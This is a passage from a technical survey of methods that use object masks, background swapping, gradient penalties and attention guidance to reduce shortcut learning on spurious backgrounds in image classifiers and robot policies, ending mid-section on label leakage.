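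Rubinstein and colleagues also used OCCAM to examine CounterAnimals, a set of real photographs showing each animal species in both common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and rarer ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Without masks, CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower in the rarer settings. With the background greyed out and the label rule applied, the gap was still 8.5 points. They conclude that the rarer photographs are harder for reasons besides the background.

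### Removing the object or changing its background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use annotations to make two kinds of additional training pictures. A *factual* picture keeps the object and its label but changes the background, for instance by shuffling the background's pixels. A *counterfactual* picture keeps the background and replaces the object with filling, so the original label no longer applies. The classifier trains on the original pictures and both new kinds. Its loss on a counterfactual picture $x_{\text{cf}}$ is

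$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}=-\log\big(1-p(y\mid x_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

where $y$ is the label of the removed object. If the classifier still gives an empty lake a 90% probability of being a waterbird, the loss is 2.3 nats. At 10%, it is 0.1.

With many classes, the classifier can lower this loss by spreading probability over all the others. With only two, as in Waterbirds, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the classifier lowers the loss by labelling an empty lake as a landbird. It therefore learns a reversed shortcut from the counterfactual pictures, which may offset the original shortcut or outweigh it.

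On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues compared these pictures with a penalty on the classifier's gradients outside the annotated region (explained below). All methods used the same ResNet-50 variant. The first two columns give percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 51.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 | 52.4 | 19.0 |
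| Counterfactual pictures | 68.7 | 53.3 | 15.4 |
| Factual pictures | 73.8 | 57.1 | 16.7 |
| Both kinds of picture | 71.5 | 58.2 | 13.3 |

Changing the backgrounds improved accuracy on random backgrounds by 5.6 points, while the gradient penalty improved it by only 0.9. The counterfactual pictures narrowed the gap more than the factual ones, but partly by lowering accuracy on matching backgrounds. Chang and colleagues suggest that the factual pictures also help the network learn more about the objects, because these pictures show each object more often.

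### Automated Background Swapping

Chang and colleagues need an outline or a box for every picture they alter. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, annotate a few hundred pictures and train a selector to handle the rest. For Waterbirds, one annotator divided each of 287 pictures into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the patches that contained the bird.

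The selector then splits every training picture into object and background by applying two thresholds to its scores. The strict threshold cuts out the object with as little of the old background as possible. The lenient one erases the whole object from the background, and an image-generation network fills the hole. During training, the method randomly rotates, resizes and shifts each object, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The predictor trains only on these composites.

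The background's class is also drawn at random, independently of the object's. The method doesn't need labels for the backgrounds, because it uses the class of the picture each background came from. In the earlier example with two equally common classes, a predictor that used only the background would now have an average loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats, the same as guessing. Using the bird rather than the background therefore lowers the loss by 0.693 nats instead of 0.199, and the 0.693 figure holds even if the original correlation was 100%.

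Roder and Schweighofer tested this on the standard Waterbirds training set and on a version without its 240 exceptions to the correlation. They also used two datasets of images produced entirely by a generative model. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in different landscapes, and Spurious Vehicles, which they created, shows four types of vehicle. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for a pretrained ResNet-50, with the spread between runs. The Spawrious column covers one of that dataset's hardest settings.

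| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds without exceptions | Spawrious | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 33.4 ± 4.4 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 9.5 ± 11.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 ± 2.3 | 79.1 ± 3.2 | 66.7 ± 1.7 | 87.5 ± 2.7 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 6.6 | 87.2 ± 1.9 |

Background swapping lost less than one point when the exceptions were removed. A ResNet-50 trained with AIM, which uses no outside information about relevance, reached at most 52.2% on Waterbirds-100%. These results come from separate experiments, but a 40-point difference is hard to attribute to training details.

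Chang and colleagues' method did worse on Waterbirds, even though it had a true outline for every picture. This may be because its training data still includes the original pictures, in which the background predicts the label.

One weakness of the Waterbirds result is that background swapping trains on birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the test set consists of exactly such pictures. Chang and colleagues had a variant that pasted backgrounds from other classes behind the objects, but they left it out of the ImageNet-9 comparison because the test pictures were made in the same way. Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles avoid this problem, and background swapping still clearly beat ERM in the settings shown. The exception was the easiest Spawrious setting, where it scored 88.9% and ERM 89.1%.

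Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods partly on worst-group accuracy in the validation set, so the experiments used some group information. For all but one competing method, they used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

The quality of the filling hardly mattered. Replacing the generated filling with the background's average colour or with shuffled pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by about two points.

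They decided against removing the background at test time because the selector would have to be reliable on every new picture and would slow each prediction. These concerns are reasonable, given how often OCCAM chose the wrong segment, but the experiments don't include masking at test time. OCCAM's results can't substitute for that experiment because they come from a much larger pretrained model that never trained on Waterbirds. The best direct comparison of different uses of an annotation is therefore still the one on ImageNet-9, where changing the background did better than penalising gradients.

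### Penalising gradients on irrelevant pixels

An annotation can also enter the loss directly. If the classifier ignores the background, a small change to a background pixel shouldn't change its output, so the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel should be close to zero. *Right for the right reasons* (RRR), a method from 2017, penalises this gradient wherever the annotated mask $m$ is zero:

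$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert(1-m)\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The formula leaves out RRR's penalty on large weights. RRR penalises the gradient only at the training pictures, so a classifier can have a small gradient there and still depend on the background. Suppose its output is $\sigma(20(b-0.5))$, where $b$ is the brightness of a corner patch that is always either dark (0.1) or bright (0.9). The slope at both values is only 0.007, but the output changes from almost 0 to almost 1 between them.

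Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the training picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R4}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert(1-m)\odot\nabla_x f_\theta\big(x+(1-m)\odot\xi\big)\big\rVert_2$$

The perturbation $\xi$ changes only the irrelevant pixels. In the example, a search radius of 0.4 reaches the point where the brightness is 0.5 and the slope is 5. If the maximum slope is at most $\delta$, changing the irrelevant pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. But this bound covers only changes within the search radius, and swapping a forest for a lake is usually a much larger change.

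Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random perturbations and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad perturbation. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 computes an upper bound on it by passing a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, but Ghitu and colleagues did this only for small networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on four image datasets.

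| Dataset | ERM | RRR | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Images in the two Decoy datasets have a patch in one corner whose shade or colour matches the label in training. ISIC consists of photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches in about half of the benign cases, and Plant consists of microscope images of leaves. All three versions of R4 beat RRR on every dataset, but the results on the real images vary a lot between runs. On Plant, the standard deviation was 20.6 points for RRR, 29.2 for Rand-R4 and 1.1 for Cert-R4.

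Ghitu and colleagues also ran R4 on a text dataset and on Salient ImageNet, which marks core and spurious regions in ImageNet pictures. With a pretrained ResNet-18 there, Adv-R4 raised a score for relative sensitivity to the core regions from 48.5 to 68.5 without lowering average accuracy. The penalty directly reduces sensitivity to the other regions, so the higher score is better evidence that the penalty worked than that the model is robust.

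The penalty suppresses only the regions that someone has marked as irrelevant. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several shortcuts available may rely more on the unmarked ones.

### Artificial Foveated Perception

The largest recent experiment with annotated masks concerns robots. A robot *policy* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a large pretrained policy and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations show how to move but not which parts of the image the movement should depend on, so the policy may learn to rely on irrelevant objects on the table. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector to mark the relevant parts and uses its masks to guide fine-tuning. MaDi also masked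 images for control, but it learned its masks from reward.

The selector, AFP, receives the video and the instruction. A small convolutional network extracts features from each frame at several resolutions, and a transformer combines them into a set of vectors called *queries*, which describe candidate regions. CLIP turns the instruction into another vector, which rescales and shifts the queries. The same scene can therefore produce different masks for "pick up the mug" and "open the drawer". If $D(u)$ is the feature vector at position $u$ and $\tilde q$ the main query after this adjustment, the mask is

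$$M(u)=\sigma\big(\tilde q^{\top}D(u)\big)$$

This is a soft mask, close to 1 on the robot's gripper and the objects it needs.

To make the training masks, an annotator clicks on relevant and irrelevant points in one video frame. SAM 2, a pretrained segmentation model, turns the clicks into a mask, and a second pretrained network tracks the masked regions through the rest of the video. Sun and colleagues annotated frames from four public robot datasets and from their own experiments. One of the four datasets, MimicGen, also supplied the simulated test tasks, so the results don't show how well AFP would mark relevant regions in an unfamiliar environment.

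### How AFP guides the policy

AFP never hides anything from the policy. Policies of this kind divide each image into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch contributes to later computations. Sun and colleagues average these weights over layers and attention heads to get one number $\bar a_i$ per patch, and average the mask over the same patch to get $w_i$. The additional loss compares the two after scaling each to sum to 1:

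$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFP}}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j\bar a_j}-\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2$$

The loss is lowest when attention has the same distribution as the mask, so a large robot arm should receive more attention than a small object it has to grasp, because the arm covers more patches.

This loss can conflict with learning the movements. Let $g_{\text{act}}$ be the gradient of the movement loss and $g_{\text{AFP}}$ that of the attention loss. When they point in opposing directions, meaning that their inner product is negative, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the second:

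$$g'_{\text{AFP}}=g_{\text{AFP}}-\frac{g_{\text{AFP}}^{\top}g_{\text{act}}}{\lVert g_{\text{act}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{act}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{act}}=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{AFP}}=(-0.5,1)$, the inner product is $-0.5$ and the corrected gradient is $(0,1)$. The correction was necessary in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. Without it, the total loss fell at first and then rose sharply.

The projection gives the movement loss priority, so the attention loss can only influence changes that don't make the movement loss worse, at least for small steps. If relying on a shortcut lowers the movement loss, the attention loss can't directly counteract that reliance. It should still be enough to discourage the shortcut when the relevant objects and the shortcut explain the demonstrations equally well.

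### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained policies on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task. For the tests with distractors, they placed three to five unrelated objects with random materials on the table. The results table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Policy | Familiar scenes, direct | Familiar scenes, AFP | Distractors, direct | Distractors, AFP |
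|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78 | 82 | 34 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | 61 | 65 | 27 | 50 |
| π0.5 | 83 | 88 | 41 | 71 |
| Motus | 86 | 89 | 53 | 79 |

When distractors were present, AFP improved performance in all 32 combinations of policy and task. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 58% to 85% on the Coffee task and from 22% to 59% on the Kitchen task. The paper doesn't report how much these rates varied between runs, but gains of this size across four policies are unlikely to be due to chance.

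Sun and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a real robot arm with five tasks, each with 300 demonstrations and 30 trials per condition. The distractors were spare furniture parts for three assembly tasks, socks for folding cloth, and an open second door for putting a garment in a cabinet. Across all tasks, the robot succeeded in about 40 of 150 trials with distractors after direct fine-tuning, and about 80 with AFP. In familiar scenes, the counts were about 90 and 103. The gain with distractors was clearest in assembling a drawer, where the success rate rose from 30% to 67%. For folding cloth, it rose from 47% to 57%, a difference of only three trials.

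The paper also measures how well the policy's attention overlaps with masks drawn by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. For π0.5 with distractors, the overlap rose from 0.159 to 0.916. But the additional loss trains attention to match AFP's masks, and AFP learned to imitate masks made with the same annotation tool. A high overlap therefore mainly confirms that the training worked, and task success is the better measure for AFP. Chang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that attention is an unreliable guide to accuracy. With a strong gradient penalty, their classifier focused on the foreground about as much as the one trained on factual pictures, but its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was 45.9%, compared with 53.3% for the other classifier and 47.5% for ordinary training.

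The success rates don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing shortcuts, because unfamiliar objects on a table could make a policy fail even if it had never relied on the surroundings. The cabinet task is a closer test of shortcut learning, because the second door was closed in every demonstration and the policy could have used it as a landmark. On that task, the success rate rose from 23% to 53%.

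All of these experiments compare AFP only with direct fine-tuning. Adding random objects to the simulated demonstrations, the robot equivalent of changing the background, would show whether the mask is necessary. Sun and colleagues mention ablations on mask quality in their abstract, but the only ablation they report removes the gradient projection. It is therefore unknown how accurate AFP's masks need to be.

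### How much annotation is enough

Marking the 287 Waterbirds pictures took a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds each. At that rate, marking the whole training set would take about 67 hours. R4 also works with an incomplete set of annotations, although it doesn't train a selector to extend them. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the training pictures were enough to reduce shortcut learning effectively. AFP's annotators need only a few clicks for a whole video, though Sun and colleagues don't report the total time or the number of frames. They say the method's main limitation is that it relies on annotation.

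For familiar objects, a segmentation model can do most of the annotation. On Spawrious, Roder and Schweighofer prompted SAM 3, a newer version of the model used for AFP, with the word "dog", and it missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the pictures. They used its masks in place of human annotation and point out that, in practice, anyone with such masks for every picture could skip the selector. On Spurious Vehicles, using complete masks instead of the trained selector raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%. They expect general segmentation models to be less reliable on industrial or scientific images, where a few hours of annotation may still be worthwhile.

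The type of annotation error also matters. Roder and Schweighofer found that marking too many patches as bird hardly affected the result, while marking only the patches that the bird filled completely reduced accuracy sharply. Ghitu and colleagues saw the same pattern with R4. Of the four errors they tried, enlarging the region marked as irrelevant so that it covered part of the core feature did the most damage, while shrinking that region did very little. An annotator who is unsure about a patch at the edge of the bird should therefore mark it as bird.

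## Where the mask is applied, and what leaks past it

Even an accurate outline of the bird may not stop a classifier from using the lake, because that also depends on where in the network the mask is applied. *Early masking* removes regions of the image before the predictor processes it. *Late masking* lets the predictor compute features from the whole image and then removes those at background locations. Late masking is convenient because the selector can use features the network computes anyway. But the features at the bird's location may already contain information about the background.

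### How the lake gets into the bird's features

A convolutional layer computes each cell of its output from a small window of its input, often 3 × 3 cells. The next layer does the same with those outputs, so the region of the image that can affect a cell, its *receptive field*, grows with depth. After ten such layers, a cell depends on 21 × 21 pixels. The receptive field grows faster after the network shrinks its grid, because neighbouring cells then lie further apart in the image. In a deep network, the receptive field of a cell over the bird can cover most of the picture. But the pixels near its centre usually have the most influence, so the features of a convolutional network tend to reflect what is at their own location.

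Vision transformers don't have this tendency built in. They turn each patch of the image into a vector, called a *token*. A 224 × 224-pixel image with 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens. In each layer, self-attention scores every pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to mix information from all the tokens into each one. A token over the bird's wing can therefore absorb information about the water in the first layer. Many transformers also have a *class token*, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them for the final classification.

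Early and late masking differ only in the order of two operations. If $h$ computes the features, $g$ turns them into class scores and $m$ is the mask, the two are

$$\hat y_{\text{early}}=g\big(h(m\odot x)\big),\qquad \hat y_{\text{late}}=g\big(m'\odot h(x)\big)$$

where $m'$ is the mask at the lower resolution of the feature grid. In the second formula, $m'$ can set every feature at the lake's location to zero, but it can't remove what $h$ has already copied from there to the bird's location.

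Soft masks have a second leak, because their weights are often small but rarely zero. If the bird fills 20% of the picture and gets a weight of 0.95, and the background fills the other 80% and gets 0.05, the background still has 17% of the total weight (0.04 out of 0.23). Later layers can also amplify a dimmed signal, which is why InfoGating adds noise.

The methods in earlier sections don't all have the same leak. CIM masks the pixels, but softly. The masks in Alshami and colleagues' AIM are hard, but they act on features. A hard mask on the input closes both leaks, and a transformer can apply one without blacking out any pixels. In their 2025 method, iFAM, Aniraj and colleagues exclude the hidden patches from self-attention by adding a matrix $M$ to the scores in every layer:

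$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt D}+M\right)V$$

The network computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens, and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the mask keeps both patch $i$ and patch $j$, and $-\infty$ if it hides either one. The softmax exponentiates each score and scales the results to sum to 1, so a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero. For example, a bird token's scores might be 2 and 1 for two bird patches and 3 for a patch of water. The three weights are then 24%, 9% and 67% without the mask, and 73%, 27% and exactly zero when the mask hides the water.

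No information can then pass from a hidden patch to a visible one, whatever the later layers learn. Information can still leak in two smaller ways. Patches on the bird's outline include a little background, and the selector takes the whole image as input, so its choice of patches could itself encode the label (label leakage).

### The same masks, early and late

In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues applied the same masks at both points and measured the difference. Their segmentation network's bird masks agreed well with the true outlines, with Dice scores of 96% on ordinary CUB photographs and 92% on the pasted backgrounds of Waterbird200. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives percentage accuracy on Waterbird200 for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) of similar size.

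| Network | Layers trained | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Last only | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | All | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B | Last only | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B | All | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

When only the last layer was trained, late masking improved the convolutional network by 12 points, compared with 14 for early masking, but it didn't improve the transformer. One would expect this if convolutional features, unlike transformer features, stay near their source.

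Training all the layers raised the early-masked ConvNeXt's score by about seven points and the late-masked one's by only half a point. One possible reason is that a network whose layers are all trainable can learn to pass background information into the cells that the mask keeps, and the classification loss rewards this. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

Aniraj and colleagues also tried applying the mask one stage before the end of ConvNeXt. In the smallest version of the network, accuracy was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with it one stage earlier, and 88.0% with it at the image. In the largest version, the corresponding accuracies were 79.4%, 79.7% and 88.2%, so masking one stage earlier made almost no difference. They couldn't find training settings stable enough to repeat this with the transformer.

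Much of the 14-point difference between early and late masking in the last row of the table depends on the class token. The classifier in that row used the class token together with the average of the patch tokens. With the patch tokens alone, late masking scored 84.5% and early masking 89.2%, a difference of 4.7 points. The class token has no location in the image, so a mask over locations can't cover it, and it can carry information from the background. Leakage through the class token doesn't explain the whole difference, because a late-masked classifier that used only the class token scored 80.5%, better than the 74.8% for the combination. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

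The same paper's results help answer whether the predictor still needs the mask at test time, a question Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping left open. With only the last layer trained, ViT-B scored 82.2% on Waterbird200 with masks only in training, 83.0% with masks only in testing, and 86.9% with both. ConvNeXt-B scored 67.2%, 68.5% and 80.1% in the same three conditions, compared with 66.0% without any masks. The convolutional network therefore gained little unless the pictures were masked in both training and testing, perhaps because large black areas are unlike anything in its pretraining.

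### iFAM

All of those masks came from a segmentation network trained on outlines. iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps) instead learns to find the object from image labels and a few assumptions about shape. Both of its stages are based on a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

The first stage, the selector, is PDiscoFormer, an earlier method by the same researchers that identifies recurring parts of objects, such as a bird's head or wing. For each of $K$ parts, it learns a *prototype*, a reference vector that all classes share. Every token gets weights over the $K$ parts and the background, which sum to 1. Besides the classification loss, the first stage has several losses that shape the parts. One makes the prototypes differ from each other, so that each captures a different part. Another is based on the assumption that the background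 is more likely to appear at the edges of the image, so part of iFAM's relevance signal rests on an assumption about how photographers frame their subjects.

The first stage's weights come close to 0 or 1 but remain slightly soft. iFAM therefore assigns each token entirely to one part or to the background, then merges all the parts into a single hard mask. Straight-through gradients carry the second stage's classification loss back to the first, so the two stages train together.

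The second stage is the predictor, another transformer, which uses the blocked attention described above to classify only the selected tokens. It also has a few register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no patch. These can attend only to the foreground, so they can't collect information about the lake as an ordinary class token can. During training, both stages also drop some parts at random.

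On Waterbirds, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 97.0%, close to the 97.2% that Aniraj and colleagues list for early masking with the true outlines. But the same pretrained transformer scored 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning without a mask, so most of this result doesn't come from iFAM. On Waterbird200, iFAM reached 86.2%, about ten points more than PDiscoFormer alone and 2.6 points less than early masking with the supervised segmentation network.

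On Waterbird200 with four parts, the overlap between iFAM's mask and the bird's true outline was 63.7% of their combined area. Using 16 parts raised the overlap to 70.2%, but accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.2%. The supervised network's Dice score of 92% is equivalent to an overlap of roughly 85% on the same scale. A mask apparently doesn't have to match the bird's outline closely to remove most of the background's influence.

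On MetaShift, where the hard group is dogs indoors, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with about 83% for the best late method that the paper singles out there. That method, called AIM in the paper's tables, is an *attentive probe* by El-Nouby and colleagues and, despite the name, is unrelated to Alshami and colleagues' masks. It replaces the usual averaging of a network's final features with learned soft weights, so it has both leaks.

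iFAM's background gap on ImageNet-9 was 2.4 points, the smallest in the paper's comparison. Because iFAM was trained on all of ImageNet, the fairest baseline in the paper is a DINOv2 transformer of the same size without a mask, which had a gap of 6.0 points. iFAM scored 91.1% on random backgrounds, compared with the transformer's 87.1%, and 93.5% on matching backgrounds, compared with 93.1%. Its gap was therefore smaller because it did better on random backgrounds, without losing accuracy on matching ones. iFAM used a single part for this test because classes as different as insects and vehicles don't have parts in common.

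### Which component does the work

The ablations remove one component of iFAM at a time, which helps to separate the effects of the two leaks from the effect of mask quality. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3% with soft masks, to 79.1% without the losses that shape the parts, and to 75.5% without the second stage. On Waterbird200, soft masks lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing the second stage lowered it by 10.1.

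On these figures, the position of the mask matters much more than the small weights of a soft mask. The 9.5 points from part shaping matter because, without its losses, the classification loss determines the regions almost by itself, and it doesn't penalise including a sofa that helps to predict "cat". A hard early mask guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected patches, but it doesn't keep patches like the sofa out of the selection.

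The ablation may overstate how much the second stage helps on MetaShift. The ablation table lists four parts for every network, but its scores without the second stage, 83.2% on average and 75.5% on the worst group, are the same as those in another table for PDiscoFormer with eight parts. This may be a coincidence. If the ablation reused the eight-part run, the matching worst-group result for iFAM is 78.8%, and the second stage adds 3.3 points instead of 13.1.

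The comparison on Waterbird200 has a different problem, because removing the second stage changes more than where the mask is applied. It also removes a transformer whose layers were all fine-tuned, leaving a first stage whose layers are mostly frozen. Aniraj and colleagues write that late masking levels off at around 76% on this dataset, even with supervised masks. But in their 2023 experiments, the late-masked transformer that used only patch tokens rose from 71.6% to 84.5% when all its layers were trained. Part of iFAM's ten-point advantage over PDiscoFormer could therefore come from fine-tuning.

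### Removing parts and tokens at test time

Because the mask consists of parts that mean roughly the same thing in every picture, a user can inspect the parts and remove one without retraining. On MetaShift with eight parts, one part consistently covered indoor objects. Removing it raised iFAM's worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part had no effect or made the result worse.

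Someone who knows what the label is supposed to mean can find such a part by looking at a few pictures. Aniraj and colleagues also propose an automatic version, which removes each part in turn and checks whether accuracy improves on a validation set. This set needs labels, and probably also enough pictures that contradict the shortcut. If nearly all the validation cats were indoors and nearly all the dogs outdoors, the indoor part would help classify them, and the automatic search would keep it.

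The second intervention works on single tokens and handles objects that the selector has never seen, such as something in a pasted background that resembles a wing. For each part, iFAM records how far the training tokens assigned to it lie from its prototype. At test time, it reclassifies a token as background if the token lies farther from the prototype than 99% of those training tokens. This requires no validation data, except any used to choose the percentage. With the 99% threshold, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MetaShift and 0.4 on Waterbirds, and accuracy on Waterbird200 rose by 0.5 to 0.7. A stricter threshold of 97% improved the Waterbird200 results by up to 1.1 points but lowered the Waterbirds result by 0.4.

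Together, the two interventions raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift by 4.2 points for iFAM, to 83.0%, but by only 1.3 points for PDiscoFormer, to 76.8%. This difference is good evidence that information leaks through receptive fields. Removing the sofa's tokens from a late mask such as PDiscoFormer's doesn't remove the information about the sofa that other tokens already contain, whereas iFAM's second stage never receives that information.

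The number of parts had a bigger effect than either intervention. iFAM with four parts reached 88.6% on MetaShift without any removal, so the interventions recovered less than half of the drop caused by using eight parts. According to the paper, when there are too many parts, some can end up on spurious objects. A user who doesn't know the shortcut would need some way to tell when there are too many parts.

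### A late mask fitted after training

Late masking may still be worthwhile when the features have stayed local, and it can be added to an existing network. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) does this for convolutional networks. It builds on Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a normally trained classifier, using a small balanced dataset in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

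They argue that DFR starts too late. Convolutional networks usually average each feature map over all its locations before the last layer. If $A[j,u]$ is the value of feature $j$ at location $u$ and there are $N$ locations, the last layer receives

$$h[j]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u A[j,u]$$

If the same feature responds to the bird in one place and the water in another, the average combines the two responses into one number. DFR can then keep or discard the number, but it can't separate its parts. Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the average with

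$$h[j]=\sum_u a[j,u]\,A[j,u]$$

where a small attention module calculates the weights $a[j,u]$ from the feature maps of each image. The weights depend on what the features contain and not on their position. DAR trains this module and the last layer on the balanced dataset and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

To measure how far a network relies on each cue, Chew and Wang used a dataset called Dominoes, which joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit correlates with it. They replace one half of the picture with the corresponding half of another picture and record how much the output changes. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from replacing the digit, their score is

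$$\text{CEP}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\right]$$

so a network that ignores the digit scores 100. The ordinary network scored 69.9, DFR 81.6 and DAR 95.2. A network trained without any correlation scored 95.6, which suggests that very little leaked past DAR's soft weights in this case. When they calculated the score for whole feature maps, most maps responded to both halves. At individual locations, however, it was usually close to 0 or 100. The receptive fields of this network evidently hadn't mixed the two halves much, though a photograph beside a digit is easier to keep apart than a bird with water on every side.

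The next table gives *minority-group accuracy*, the average accuracy on test images that contradict the correlation. Figures are percentages, with standard deviations over three runs. They aren't comparable with those in earlier tables, because this measure is less strict than worst-group accuracy and Chew and Wang made their own training splits. The network is a ResNet-18 without pretraining. Spuco-Animals is a four-class version of Waterbirds.

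| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 ± 1.6 | 75.6 ± 0.8 | 79.0 ± 0.4 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 ± 1.0 | 94.6 ± 1.4 | 98.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 74.6 ± 0.7 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 ± 1.7 | 63.2 ± 1.0 | 67.1 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA | 90.8 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 1.3 | 97.4 ± 0.5 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 87.1 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.0 |

DAR beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On most of them, this margin is smaller than DFR's own gain over ordinary training, so the balanced data contributes more than the attention does. Distributionally robust optimisation, using group labels, did better than both on Waterbirds, at 76.7%.

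The extra parameters in the attention module don't seem to explain the improvement. On Spuco-Animals, Chew and Wang also retrained the network's last convolutional layer together with DFR, which adjusts many more parameters than DAR does but performed worse. On a version of Colored MNIST where the digits themselves are coloured, so that no mask can separate shape from colour, DAR did about as well as DFR.

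The attention module learns which features are relevant only from the balanced dataset. When Chew and Wang trained it to predict the digit in Dominoes, the score for reliance on the photograph fell to 6.1. The dataset contains 1,000 pictures for each task, and building it requires knowing what the shortcut is and finding enough exceptions to it.

### What early masking costs

DAR adds only a small module to one pass through the network. iFAM needs two passes, because the selector must process the whole image before the predictor can start. The second pass takes less computation if the object is small. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that a standard transformer needs about 17.5 billion operations for an image with 196 tokens. If the mask keeps 60 of them, the second pass adds 5.3 billion operations, or 30%. If it keeps all of them, the total doubles. When the predictor processes several images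 together, it pads each one to the length of the longest, so a single close-up slows the whole batch. On a consumer graphics card, iFAM classified 151 small images per second, or 43 at the higher resolution used for CUB, without optimisation for speed.

Masking also removes context that would have helped the classifier. On unaltered CUB photographs, iFAM scored between 90.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.6% for the fine-tuned transformer without a mask. On the original ImageNet-9 pictures, it scored 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for an unmasked DINOv2 transformer. Some of this loss may come from errors in the masks, since early masking with the supervised segmentation network reached 91.4% on CUB.

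These losses are small, but most CUB photographs show the bird large and in focus, so the background adds little that the bird doesn't already show. When two species look alike but live in different places, a birdwatcher would use the habitat to tell them apart, but iFAM's predictor can't. Benchmarks that shuffle the backgrounds can't measure this loss, because they make the habitat uninformative by design.

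## How a mask can pass the label to the classifier

Label leakage is possible even with a hard early mask like iFAM's. A selector that can classify the whole image could encode its answer in the pattern of the mask, and the predictor could then output that answer without using the visible pixels.

Suppose the task is to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The selector leaves only pixel number 7 visible when the image shows a 7, only pixel number 3 when it shows a 3, and so on. The predictor then only has to learn which position goes with which digit. It is right whenever the selector is, without using the value of any pixel, even though the mask hides 99.9% of the image.

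This code works only if the predictor can tell a visible pixel from a hidden one. If hidden pixels turn black and pixel 7 was already black, the signal disappears, and the selector has to use a pixel on the pen stroke instead. This seems to be a minor obstacle. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an earlier method for explaining predictions, to show a single pixel per image, and it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

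### Why joint training favours a code

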